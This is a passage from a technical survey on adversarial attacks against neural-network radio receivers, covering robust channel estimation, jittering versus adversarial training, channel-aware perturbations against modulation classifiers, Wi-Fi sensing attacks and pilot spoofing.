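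Most of the proof shows that no other symmetric matrix does better. Because noise outside the subspace is equally likely to have either sign, averaging over the two signs shows that responding to it never lowers the worst-case error. If an estimator shrinks some directions inside the subspace more than others, replacing the unequal shrinkage factors with their average does not increase the expected error, because the channel and noise have the same statistics in all of those directions and the error is a convex function of the factors.

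That leaves only $\alpha$ to choose. Without an attacker, the error is $\mathbf{v} = -(1-\alpha)\mathbf{c} + \alpha\mathbf{z}$, as before, with average energy

$$E_{\mathrm{benign}} = (1-\alpha)^2 S + \alpha^2 N.$$

The attacker points the perturbation along $\mathbf{v}$, which makes the error longer by $\alpha\varepsilon$. In a subspace with many dimensions the length of $\mathbf{v}$ hardly varies between draws, so

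$$E_{\mathrm{adv}} = \left(\alpha\varepsilon + \sqrt{E_{\mathrm{benign}}}\right)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{E_{\mathrm{benign}}} = S - \alpha(S+N).$$

Multiplying out the benign error shows that $(S+N)\,E_{\mathrm{benign}} = SN + \left(S-\alpha(S+N)\right)^2$ for any $\alpha$. At the optimum the last term equals $\varepsilon^2 E_{\mathrm{benign}}$, and therefore

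$$E_{\mathrm{benign}} = \frac{SN}{S+N-\varepsilon^2}.$$

Substituting this into the previous condition gives the formula for $\alpha$. With no attacker, the benign error is the LMMSE value, $SN/(S+N)$. Robustness therefore multiplies this error by $(S+N)/(S+N-\varepsilon^2)$, which depends only on the ratio of the attacker's energy to the energy the receiver gets inside the subspace.

In the worked example, the shrinkage factor falls from 0.909 to 0.818. The benign error rises from 0.091 to 0.100, a loss of 0.4 dB, and the worst-case error falls from 0.347 to 0.331, a gain of 0.2 dB. These figures use the large-dimension formula. In the example's 12 dimensions, the worst-case error falls by the same amount, from 0.343 to 0.327. For a fixed perturbation inside the subspace that does not depend on the receiver's noise, the average error falls from 0.174 to 0.167.

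The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, choosing the best $\alpha$ for each.

| Perturbation energy (PSR at the receiver) | Shrinkage $\alpha$ | Benign error | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of LMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (−20 dB) | 0.882 | 0.092 (−10.4 dB) | 0.153 (−8.2 dB) | 0.154 (−8.1 dB) |
| 0.1 (−10 dB) | 0.818 | 0.100 (−10.0 dB) | 0.331 (−4.8 dB) | 0.347 (−4.6 dB) |
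| 0.3 (−5.2 dB) | 0.733 | 0.125 (−9.0 dB) | 0.570 (−2.4 dB) | 0.639 (−1.9 dB) |
| 0.5 (−3 dB) | 0.647 | 0.167 (−7.8 dB) | 0.749 (−1.3 dB) | 0.892 (−0.5 dB) |
| 0.9 (−0.5 dB) | 0.299 | 0.500 (−3.0 dB) | 0.982 (−0.1 dB) | 1.355 (1.3 dB) |

The robust linear estimator's benign error stays almost flat for attack budgets up to about −10 dB, then climbs steeply to 1 as the attacker's energy approaches the channel's. At −20 dB, robustness raises benign error and lowers worst-case error by less than 1% each, so LMMSE is already close to the best linear estimator for the worst case. At −3 dB, the benign error nearly doubles, and the estimate under attack is still poor.

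For a fixed budget, the first part of the move away from LMMSE gives the largest reduction in worst-case error per unit of added benign error. LMMSE minimizes benign error, so lowering $\alpha$ slightly from there barely raises benign error but still reduces worst-case error. At the −10 dB budget, going half of the way from $\alpha = 0.909$ to $0.818$ gives about three quarters of the full move's reduction in worst-case error and one quarter of its rise in benign error.

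### Training with extra noise

Engineers who use a neural network cannot set $\alpha$ directly. They can instead use adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation because it searches for a harmful perturbation at every training step. Jittering is a much simpler option that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the inputs during training and otherwise minimises the ordinary average error.

In the subspace model the two methods lead to the same estimator. Training with added noise of energy $W$ inside the subspace raises the noise energy there from $N$ to $N + W$, so the best shrinkage factor becomes $S/(S+N+W)$. Every positive $\alpha$ below $S/(S+N)$ corresponds to some $W$. In the worked example, $W = 0.122$ gives $\alpha = 0.818$. Since the added noise spreads over all 120 pilot tones, its total energy has to be $10W = 1.22$, which is more than the energy of the channel. A network that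 will operate with noise energy 1 would therefore train with noise energy 2.2.

The equivalence depends on all the nonzero gains being the same. For a linear estimator, jittering penalises the sum of the squared gains, which determines how much random noise reaches the output, while an attacker mainly exploits the largest gain. In the subspace model every nonzero gain equals $\alpha$, so lowering the sum also lowers the largest gain. If the pilots capture some directions of the channel more strongly than others, the best gains are unequal, and lowering the sum of squares is no longer equivalent to lowering the largest gain.

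For that case, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture what the best linear estimator is but do not prove it. They supported the conjecture with simulations of a 50-dimensional signal in 100 dimensions, with measurements that weakened progressively from one direction to the next. Adversarial training reached essentially the error the conjecture predicts, while jittering ended slightly above it even at its best noise level.

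They also trained U-nets, a common type of convolutional network, on three imaging tasks and attacked them with projected gradient steps. In denoising, where the network sees the whole image plus noise, jittering matched the robustness of adversarial training with lower benign error. The best jittering noise level agreed well with the linear formula once they treated the images as lying in a subspace of 32,000 out of 49,152 dimensions.

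In the other two tasks, deconvolution (reversing a known blur) and MRI reconstruction from a quarter of the measurements, jittering made the networks clearly more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training did. The results are plotted but not tabulated, so the difference from adversarial training is hard to state exactly. Jittering also tended to produce smoother images, most noticeably in deconvolution. Of the three tasks, MRI reconstruction is the closest to channel estimation from sparse pilots.

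For denoising, adversarial training with three search steps per update took 9.7 GPU hours, while jittering and ordinary training took 3.0 each. A penalty on the network's squared gains made it about as robust as jittering did, with slightly worse benign error, but each pass over the data took four times as long. Weight decay, which penalises the size of the network's weights, gave worse results than either jittering or the gain penalty, although these three methods are equivalent for a linear estimator in the subspace model.

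### When the pilots leave the channel open

The worked example has 120 pilots for 12 unknowns. A receiver with fewer pilots may be unable to tell two different channels apart. An echo with delay $\tau$ turns the phase of the channel by $2\pi\Delta f\,\tau$ from each subcarrier to the next, where $\Delta f$ is the subcarrier spacing. Suppose the pilots occupy every fourth subcarrier, and the echo in a second channel arrives $1/(4\Delta f)$ later than in the first. The phase of the second channel then turns by an extra quarter circle per subcarrier, or a full circle from one pilot to the next. The two channels therefore have the same values on every pilot but differ on the data cells between pilots. Averaged over all subcarriers, their difference has twice the energy of either channel.

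With 30 kHz subcarrier spacing, the extra delay is 8.3 microseconds, or 2.5 km of extra path, and a receiver can usually assume that no such echo exists. If the pilots occupy only every 24th subcarrier, the extra path is about 420 m, which is plausible outdoors. The sparser pilot grids proposed for 6G would make such ambiguities more common.

When two channels match exactly on the pilots, the receiver gives the same answer for both. If they are a distance $D$ apart, the answer must be wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of them. When they match almost exactly, an estimator can get both right, but only with a large gain. Let the two channels be $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}'$, a distance $D$ apart, and let their noise-free pilots $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ be a distance $r$ apart. (Here $r$ is a distance, not the stable rank.) Suppose the estimator recovers each channel to within a distance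 $a$. By the triangle inequality,

$$D \le \|\mathbf{h}-f(\mathbf{y})\| + \|f(\mathbf{y})-f(\mathbf{y}')\| + \|f(\mathbf{y}')-\mathbf{h}'\| \le 2a + \|f(\mathbf{y})-f(\mathbf{y}')\|.$$

The two outputs are therefore at least $D - 2a$ apart, while the inputs are only $r$ apart. Somewhere on the line between the two inputs, the local gain must be at least

$$\frac{D-2a}{r}.$$

With $D = 1$, $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$, the gain is at least 80. If the channel and the received pilots each have energy 1, the benign error on these two channels is at most 0.01, or −20 dB. An attacker can add the difference $\mathbf{y}'-\mathbf{y}$, which has energy 0.0001, a PSR of −40 dB. The receiver then returns an estimate within 0.1 of the wrong channel, so the error has energy at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$, or −0.9 dB. Halving $r$, the distance between the received pilots, would double the bound, while perfect recovery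 ($a = 0$) would raise it only from 80 to 100.

The argument assumes that the estimator is accurate on both channels, and random noise limits how often it can be. If noise of total energy 0.01 spreads over 120 pilots, its standard deviation along the line joining $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ is 0.009, about the same as $r$. No receiver could then distinguish the channels reliably, and the error would be large in a benign test where both were common. The weakness can still go unnoticed if engineers trained and tested the estimator with little or no noise, or if one of the two channels is too rare to affect the average.

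### Accuracy that comes from the prior

Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for any continuous reconstruction method, neural or classical. They use one number, $\eta$, for both the recovery error and the difference between the measurements, which gives a gain of at least $(D-2\eta)/\eta$. In the example above, $\eta$ would have to be 0.1 and the bound would be 8, much weaker than when the two quantities are kept separate. Their theorem also shows that the instability occupies a ball of inputs around $\mathbf{y}$, so an attacker does not have to hit one exact point. The theorem still applies when a method recovers one signal well and a nearly identical one badly, with $D$ measured to the wrong answer.

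A method with low gain can still report details that are absent. Another theorem in the same paper concerns a method with gain at most $L$ that accurately reconstructs a signal containing a certain detail, where the detail changes the measurements by at most a small amount $\delta$. When the detail is absent, the method must still reproduce it, to within $(1+2L)\delta$. With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a stable channel estimator that accurately reconstructs a channel with a nearly invisible echo would also report that echo, to within 0.05, for the same channel without it. The paper demonstrates the effect with a network trained to reconstruct a brain image with an added cartoon mouse and thumb. The mouse did not affect the measurements, but the thumb clearly did. Given the measurements of the plain brain, the network drew the mouse but not the thumb.

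An estimator for two nearly indistinguishable channels must therefore be either accurate on both and unstable, or stable and wrong on at least one. Choosing which one to get wrong requires a prior, an assumption about which channels are likely. LMMSE takes its prior from the covariance matrix, and a network learns one from its training examples. A good prior lowers the average error because the channel it favours is usually the right one. But the choice can't be checked from the received pilots in any particular case, and an attacker needs only a little energy to change those pilots into those of another channel.

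Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an experiment based on one by Genzel and colleagues. They trained three copies of a network to reconstruct images from about 17% of the Fourier measurements, one each on noise-free, slightly noisy and very noisy data. Training with more noise made the network more stable but less accurate. Jittering has the same trade-off, but the loss of accuracy here was significant, unlike the 0.4 dB loss in the subspace model.

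Two of their other results are weaker than they may appear. The first is that a method with a small error on a finite set of signals will, with high probability, produce false details on infinitely many larger classes of signals that contain the set. The proof constructs those classes to suit the method, so the theorem does not show that real channels form such a class. The second is that random noise has a nonzero probability of producing a harmful perturbation. This is true of any noise that can take every value, and the probability may be as small as the one in $10^{27}$ calculated earlier. The accompanying theorem makes the probability high by giving the noise a small mean in the harmful direction, which amounts to having an attacker. In their test on AUTOMAP, the reconstruction broke down even though the mean came from perturbations computed for a different image. This is better evidence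 that a fixed perturbation can be harmful than that ordinary noise can.

A later paper, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a method has to rely on its prior. It studies the feasible set, which contains all the plausible signals that could have produced a given measurement. It proves that if a method always returns a plausible signal consistent with its input, any false detail it adds is no larger than a limit that depends on how far apart signals in the same feasible set can be. Below that limit, small false details are inevitable for any method that is too stable, and for any consistent method whose answers are too tightly concentrated. The paper's algorithms estimate the size of the feasible set from samples, without knowing the true signal, and were tested on MRI and satellite images. Radio engineers could in principle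 run the same calculation on a pilot pattern and a library of channels before training any network, but they could underestimate the size of the feasible set if the library is incomplete.

### When robustness need not cost accuracy

The bound on the gain stays small if different channels always produce clearly different pilots. In the worked example, the pilots preserve distances inside the subspace, so $r = D$ and the bound is below 1. More generally, if any two plausible channels a distance $D$ apart have pilots at least $D/K$ apart, the bound never exceeds $K$. Compressed sensing, which recovers signals with few nonzero components from few measurements, relies on a condition of this kind, the robust null space property. Gottschling and colleagues note that their theorems generally do not apply to classical sparse methods when this property holds. A radio channel with few echoes could plausibly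 satisfy the property if there are enough pilots and they are suitably placed.

The subspace formula gives no trade-off when $N = 0$. The benign error $SN/(S+N-\varepsilon^2)$ is then zero for every $\varepsilon^2 < S$, and the ordinary estimator is already the most robust linear one. The trade-off in this model comes from having to suppress noise and perturbations together.

For components that choose between categories, such as modulation classifiers, the distance between categories plays a similar role. *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (Wang, Aeron and colleagues, 2020) traces the trade-off in classification to the geometry of the data and the limits on the perturbation. If inputs from different categories are always more than twice the attacker's perturbation budget apart, a perturbed input can have come from only one category, so a classifier can in principle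 be right with and without an attacker.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, report that a hybrid method called ACID can be both accurate and stable. ACID reconstructs an image with a network, then uses compressed sensing to make it sparse. It computes the measurements that this image would produce, passes the difference from the real measurements back through the network, and repeats the cycle. When applied to Ell 50 and DAGAN, two of the networks that Antun and colleagues had found unstable, ACID scored higher than either the network or compressed sensing alone, including under adversarial perturbations.

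This doesn't contradict the theorems, because repeated correction can remove only errors that change the measurements. Wu and colleagues assume that the network's error is always smaller than the image and that the part of the error that doesn't affect the measurements is small. That is reasonable if the sparse prior leaves only similar images to choose from. For a channel estimator, the same kind of correction would catch an estimate that disagrees with the received pilots, but not one that fits pilots an attacker has changed.

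### Beyond linear estimators

The subspace theorem describes the best that a linear estimator can do, and a trained network may be far from it. Removing the fault from the faulty network described earlier would lower its benign error slightly and its error under attack by much more. The small improvement for LMMSE in the worked example therefore doesn't indicate how much a network with excess gain could improve.

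The loss of benign accuracy may also be larger than the formula suggests if the channel is not Gaussian. The estimator with the lowest benign error is then a mixture of filters, which can strongly amplify small input changes where it switches from one filter to another. Making it robust requires smoothing those transitions, which can lose some of the accuracy that justified using a network. The theorem also does not rule out a nonlinear estimator with a lower worst-case error than the best linear one.

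Some predictions of the linear theory do hold for neural networks. In denoising, the task closest to the linear model, Krainovic and colleagues confirmed the predicted best jittering level. They also confirmed that an adversarially trained U-net starts to output zero when the perturbation has about as much energy as the image, as the formula for $\alpha$ predicts. In deconvolution and MRI, the ordinary networks were more sensitive to attack, and the linear theory provides only a conjecture for the best estimator.

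## How an attacker's signal reaches a learned receiver

In the calculations above, the attacker adds a perturbation directly to the received pilots. Most published attacks on learned receivers similarly add it to the network's input in simulation. A real attacker has to transmit from an antenna some distance away, and the radio path changes the signal's strength and phase before it arrives.

### The signal model

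Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received signal as

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{H}_t\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{H}_a\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{w}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the legitimate signal, $\mathbf{H}_t$ the channel from its transmitter to the receiver, and $\mathbf{w}$ the noise. The attacker sends the waveform $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ through its own channel $\mathbf{H}_a$, so the perturbation that enters the network is $\mathbf{H}_a\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Adding a perturbation on a computer is equivalent to setting $\mathbf{H}_a$ to the identity matrix. Both channel matrices are diagonal, so they multiply each signal entry by one complex number, which is accurate for OFDM subcarriers. Modulation classifiers usually take time samples instead, where a diagonal matrix omits the echoes that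 mix neighbouring samples.

The attacker first needs enough power at the receiver, which is not much of an obstacle if the attacker is nearby. Kim and colleagues use a path-loss exponent of 2.7 to represent an urban cellular network. Under the standard formula, received power then falls by 27 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. An attacker ten times closer to the receiver than the legitimate transmitter can therefore reach a PSR of −20 dB there while transmitting 47 dB less power.

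An attacker's phase at the receiver is hard to control. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is 8.6 cm. Moving the attacker's antenna 4.3 cm towards the receiver shifts the phase of the arriving signal by 180 degrees, and a small perturbation designed to increase the receiver's error then reduces it. The attacker's oscillator also runs at a slightly different frequency from the legitimate transmitter's. A difference of one part in ten million is 350 Hz at 3.5 GHz, which shifts the phase by about 60 degrees over a half-millisecond slot.

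Timing errors have a similar effect in OFDM, because a delay rotates the phase a little further on each successive subcarrier. Across a grid of 312 subcarriers spaced 30 kHz apart, a delay of 107 nanoseconds, in which radio waves travel only 32 m, produces a full turn of phase. A perturbation with equal strength on every subcarrier then arrives orthogonal to the intended one.

An attacker who knows $\mathbf{H}_a$ can correct for the channel before transmitting. If the receiver also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can estimate the channel from those transmissions, because a radio path has the same effect in both directions. This doesn't work against a receiver that only listens, such as a spectrum monitor running a modulation classifier.

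Few attackers could compute a perturbation for the current input in time. If a classifier takes 128 samples at a million samples per second, its input lasts 128 microseconds, and the attacker would have to receive the signal, compute a gradient and transmit within that time. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker prepares it in advance.

An attacker without access to the network can train a substitute for the same task and design perturbations against it, since perturbations often transfer from one network to another.

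### The first measurements on modulation classifiers

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, measured the gap on a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 modulation types. Each input has 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers. They attacked a small convolutional network by adding the perturbations directly to its input.

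They introduced PSR together with a second measure, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which compares the perturbation's power with the noise power. In decibels, PNR equals PSR plus SNR. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is as strong as the noise, PNR is 0 dB and PSR is −10 dB.

Their white-box attack computed a gradient step towards each wrong modulation type, used a bisection search to find the shortest step in each direction that changed the classifier's answer, and kept the shortest of these. At each of the three SNRs they plotted, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification, and one several times weaker still reduced accuracy significantly. The reason is the same as for the estimators earlier. The noise is spread over all 256 input dimensions, so a perturbation of equal strength is 16 times the noise's standard deviation along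 the direction of the perturbation.

This attack requires the exact input, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation. They computed the gradient direction for a sample of inputs and took their first principal component, the direction they have most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, the fixed perturbation cut accuracy by half, much more than Gaussian noise of the same power did. With 50 inputs, the computation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method.

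They then computed the perturbation on a fully connected substitute network instead of the receiver's own, and shifted it circularly by a random number of samples to represent an attacker who isn't synchronised with the transmitter. The shifted perturbation was nearly as harmful as the original. A circular shift is a fair model of a timing error if the attacker repeats the same waveform without a break, because any window of 128 samples then contains a shifted copy. It doesn't model errors in phase or frequency, and in these experiments the attacker's signal suffered no loss or fading on its way to the receiver.

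### Inverting, matching and averaging the channel

Kim and colleagues kept the dataset and the classifier but passed the perturbation through a simulated channel. Its strength varied with distance, shadowing (random losses from obstacles) and Rayleigh fading (rapid variation caused by many overlapping echoes). The perturbation designed without accounting for the channel had little effect, and at a low perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) the classifier was almost as accurate as it was without an attack.

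They compared several ways of correcting for the channel. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the received signal. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about the real part of $\mathbf{g}^H\mathbf{H}_a\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Channel inversion divides each entry of the desired perturbation by the channel, so that exactly the desired pattern arrives, and then scales the whole waveform down to the power limit. Matching multiplies each entry by the complex conjugate of the channel instead:

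$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{H}_a^H\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{H}_a^H\mathbf{g}\|}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other waveform of the same energy raises the loss more to first order. To illustrate the difference with two entries, suppose the gradient is equally strong on both, the channel passes the first at full amplitude and the second at a tenth, and the attacker transmits energy 1.

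| Attacker's waveform | Energy received | Rise in loss, relative to a perfect channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the channel | 0.505 | 0.55 |
| Inverts the channel | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Matches the channel | 0.990 | 0.71 |

Inversion puts 99% of its energy into the weak entry. Matching puts almost all of it where the channel is strong, but this makes the received pattern lopsided. Ignoring the channel looks tolerable here only because the channel doesn't change the phase. If the channel also shifted the phase by 180 degrees, the 0.55 would become −0.55, while the other two rows would stay the same.

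The simulation results were consistent with this ranking. Matching clearly beat inversion, and a matched attack for which any wrong answer counted as success did best at most power levels. Kim and colleagues also tried a compromise that minimises the squared distance between the received and desired perturbations under the power limit. The solution on each entry is proportional to $h^*/(|h|^2+\lambda)$, where $h$ is the channel for that entry. With $\lambda = 0$ this is inversion, and as $\lambda$ grows very large it approaches matching.

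An attacker that knows only the distribution of its channel can draw many channels at random, compute an attack for each and transmit the first principal component of those attacks. This statistical attack was much weaker than one computed with the exact channel. A universal perturbation, built from 40 previously collected signals and the exact channel without knowing the current input, also did better than attacks that had only the channel's distribution. In this test, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the input.

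Averaging works poorly because the average of $\mathbf{H}_a$ is zero when the phase of the attacker's channel is equally likely to take any value. The average first-order effect of any fixed waveform is then also zero. A fixed waveform can still cause errors, because some inputs lie so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation in either direction changes the answer.

The attack also depended on knowledge of the network. When designed on a substitute with the same architecture but different training data, it did about as well as the attack limited to channel statistics. With a slightly different architecture, it fell to roughly the level of the attack that ignored the channel, at least at high PNR. Sadeghi and Larsson had found much better transfer without a channel. An attack designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, so Kim and colleagues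 designed a single waveform for both channels that could fool both receivers at once. As a defence, they added Gaussian noise during training and testing, a form of randomised smoothing.

Their accuracies are plotted, without a table of values. The SNR is 10 dB, so each PSR is 10 dB below the plotted PNR. The curves are hard to convert into a required transmit power because, although the attacks have a limit on transmitted energy, the paper does not specify whether the PNR refers to the transmitted or the received perturbation.

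### Perturbations that change every time

If a universal perturbation is always the same, the receiver can estimate it by comparing received pilots with their known values, then subtract it. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, instead trained a generator network that turns random numbers into a different universal perturbation each time. They rotated each perturbation by a random phase during training so that the attack would not depend on phase alignment, and measured PSR at the receiver.

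On the modulation dataset at 10 dB SNR, the generator did no better than a single fixed perturbation when the receiver had no defence. When the receiver tried to subtract the perturbation, the fixed one reduced accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator's perturbations reduced it to 23%. Random guessing among the 11 modulation types would score 9%.

The 23% figure comes from a test in which the receiver did not have the attacker's generator. It trained its own and subtracted that generator's output, which mostly added a second perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues note that this made the receiver perform worse than it did with no defence, so part of the loss comes from the defence. They also report the figure without a PSR. When they gave the receiver the attacker's exact generator, subtraction removed the effect of the attack. Averaging 10,000 pilots also worked, because the generated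 perturbations resembled one another, until the researchers added a training term that made them less alike.

The same attack also degraded two other learned systems. The BLER of an end-to-end autoencoder rose by four orders of magnitude at a PSR of −6 dB, even after adversarial training. The other system was a network that detects OFDM data directly from 64 pilots and a data block. Its bit error rate rose ninefold at a PSR of −10 dB, despite a defence that made a single fixed perturbation almost harmless.

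The generator could also make its perturbations look like noise. A second network trained to tell them from Gaussian noise had an F1 score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. After Bahramali and colleagues trained the generator to imitate noise, the score fell to about 0.6 and the attack became only slightly weaker. The test covered only one detector, which looked at the shape of the perturbation and not at the extra power in the received signal.

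The random phase is the only channel effect on the attacker's signal in these experiments. There is no fading or path loss, so the results apply to an attacker who can already deliver the stated power.

Later work varies the attacker's equipment and knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020) considers an attacker with several antennas. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023), the attacker has the classifier and its training data but knows only the channel's statistics. Zhai and colleagues also use statistical channel knowledge to attack learned channel-state feedback with false pilots.

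Tests with real radios are less common, and they do not always include a separate attacker. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test between two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet apart. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over that range, but accuracy on both clean and perturbed signals changed by less than 1%. One radio transmitted the signal with the perturbation already added, so both passed through the same channel and the PSR, phase and timing stayed as designed. The test shows that a perturbation still works after passing through radio hardware and a short-range channel, but it does not show whether a second transmitter could deliver it.

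### When the attacker does not know the distance

In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal tested how much the matched attack depends on good channel information, using the same dataset and classifier at 10 dB SNR. When the attacker knew the exact channel, path loss made almost no difference because, with no cap on its transmit power, the attacker raised it until the perturbation arrived at the intended strength.

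When the attacker knew only the distribution of the fading, the attack was much weaker, even if the attacker had the right distance. Sinha and Soysal then fixed the attacker's guesses at 10 for the distance and 2.7 for the path-loss exponent, and varied the true values. The attack failed at every PNR up to 0 dB (a PSR of −10 dB) when the true distance was 20 or 100, or when the true exponent was 4.

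The standard path-loss formula gives the size of these mistakes. Doubling the distance weakens the attacker's signal by 8 dB, a tenfold increase weakens it by 27 dB, and the higher exponent weakens it by 13 dB. The plotted PNR is presumably the attacker's target, since a PNR measured on arrival would already include these losses.

An attacker who is unsure of the distance to the receiver can transmit more power, though the signal will be conspicuous if the receiver is closer than expected. Sinha and Soysal's conclusion that attacks are likely to fail without a precise distance estimate is therefore too strong as a general rule, and is best read as applying to attackers who must stay near the noise level. The statistical attack was also weak because the phase was unknown, and extra power is much less help against an unknown phase.

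### Realisable perturbations in Wi-Fi sensing

The largest comparison of free and constrained perturbations comes from Wi-Fi sensing, which infers what people are doing from how their bodies change the channel. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested five architectures, from a plain fully connected network to a transformer, on four datasets. Two are for recognising activities and two for identifying people, and each pair has one dataset from a laboratory and one from commercial devices in real buildings.

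The study ran each attack twice with the same energy budget. In the first version, the perturbation could take any value on any subcarrier, antenna and time step. In the second, it was smoothed over frequency and time and correlated across antennas, in line with how real indoor channels vary. The study also penalised perturbed data that looked statistically different from clean data. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on activity recognition, averaged over the architectures.

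| Attack | Laboratory, free | Laboratory, constrained | Real buildings, free | Real buildings, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 19.3 |
| Transferred from another network | 8.8 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| Universal | 59.1 | 30.3 | 72.3 | 20.5 |

The constraints cut the attacks' success rates by half to three quarters and made the attacks slower to compute. For one recurrent network, success fell from 98.4% to 30.3% while the time per input rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. The white-box and transfer rows average over PSRs from −40 to −5 dB, but the universal row covers only −10 dB, so the rows are not evidence that universal perturbations match white-box ones.

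The constraints had no consistent effect on person identification. White-box success fell from 8.2% to 7.0% in the laboratory and rose from 2.2% to 5.4% in real buildings, and the spread between settings was much larger than these differences. Every constrained perturbation was also available to the free attack, so an exact search could not have done worse without the constraints, and the rise is a sign that the search was imperfect. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently harder to attack than activity recognition. However, their attacks on identification had to produce a particular wrong person, while any wrong activity counted as a success.

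These perturbations were added to the CSI after the receiver had extracted it, not transmitted, because automatic gain control and synchronisation make it hard to compute gradients back to the antenna. The study describes its constraints as a proxy for a real channel. The constrained figures are therefore better estimates of the risk than the unconstrained ones, but an over-the-air attacker could do better or worse.

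### What an adversarial accuracy has to state

A classifier's accuracy under attack on the same dataset can be anywhere from zero to its benign accuracy, depending on choices that readers can't infer from a single accuracy figure.

Studies measure the attacker's budget at different points. Sadeghi and Larsson, and Bahramali and colleagues, measure the perturbation-to-signal ratio at the receiver, while Kim and colleagues limit the energy the attacker transmits. With the distance and exponent that Kim and colleagues use, path loss separates the two by 27 dB under the standard formula, or by 54 dB if the formula applies to amplitude, as they write it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measure the budget on channel state information after subtracting each subcarrier's average, so −10 dB in their study is a different quantity from −10 dB at an antenna.

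Each reported result also needs a separate description of what the attacker knows about the channel, the input, the network and the timing. The term "white-box" covers only knowledge of the network. Sadeghi and Larsson's input-specific and universal perturbations are both white-box attacks, but at the same strength the input-specific one can fool the classifier every time and the universal one about half the time.

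The last choice is which channels to average over. Suppose an attack always succeeds when its received PSR is above −15 dB and never succeeds below that. Over a fixed channel that delivers −10 dB, the success rate is 100%. If the channel instead has Rayleigh fading with the same average power, the received power varies from draw to draw, and the attack succeeds in $e^{-0.316}$, or 73%, of them. With an average of −20 dB, the success rate is 0% over the fixed channel and 4% over the fading channel. An attacker who can try several positions and stay at the best one will do better than either fading average.

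## Attacks on learned channel estimators

An attack on a modulation classifier succeeds when it crosses a decision boundary, but a channel estimator has no such boundary, so a study has to fix a perturbation budget and report how large the estimation error becomes. That error doesn't fully measure the harm, which depends on how many bits the receiver gets wrong when it decodes data with the estimate.

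### From estimation error to wrong bits

On a data cell the receiver gets $y = hx + w$, where $x$ has average energy 1, and works with the estimate $\hat h = h + e$. Substituting $h = \hat h - e$ gives

$$y = \hat h x + (w - e x).$$

An estimation error $e$ acts like extra noise of energy $|e|^2$. Suppose the channel has energy 1 and the noise is 10 dB weaker. An estimate with an NMSE of −20 dB raises the total noise by 10%, or 0.4 dB. At −10 dB the noise doubles, and at −5 dB it is about four times as strong. If the demapper still assumes the original noise level, then at −10 dB its LLRs are about twice as large as they should be, and the decoder gives too much weight to wrong bits.

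Two errors of equal energy can also do very different amounts of harm. QPSK modulation carries two bits in the signs of a symbol's real and imaginary parts. If the estimator returns half the true channel, the error has a quarter of the channel's energy (−6 dB), but the signs don't change. If it returns the right strength with the phase off by 29 degrees, the error has the same energy, but one of the two bits loses about 8 dB of its margin against noise. An attacker who maximises NMSE may therefore choose a perturbation that does little harm to the data.

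Optimising an attack directly for bit errors requires a gradient through the decoder, the demapper and the equaliser. Ulbricht, Marti and colleagues (2024) released PyJama, a library that makes this possible in simulation. It adds jammers to Nvidia's link simulator Sionna, keeps the whole chain differentiable, and includes examples with error-correcting codes and moving users. Most of the studies of learned estimators below consider only the estimation error.

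### What false pilots do to classical estimators

An attacker can disrupt channel estimation without knowing anything about the neural network. In pilot jamming, the attacker sends interference on the cells that carry pilots. In the 5G slot described earlier, pilots fill one cell in 14, so jamming only those cells takes 11.5 dB less energy than jamming the whole grid at the same power per cell. In pilot spoofing, the attacker sends the victim's pilot sequence at the same time as the victim, so the receiver measures the sum of the victim's and the attacker's channels.

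Spoofing is useful to an eavesdropper when uplink and downlink share a frequency. The base station estimates the channel from the uplink pilots and uses the estimate to aim its downlink beam, so a spoofed pilot pulls part of the beam towards the attacker. With one antenna and pilots of energy 1, the least-squares estimate becomes

$$\hat h_{\mathrm{LS}} = h + \sqrt{\rho}\,g + w,$$

where $g$ is the attacker's channel and $\rho$ is the PSR at the base station. If $g$ and $h$ have the same average energy, the spoofed pilot adds an error of $\rho$ times the channel's energy, and a better receiver with less noise can't remove it. At equal power the estimate is as bad as answering zero.

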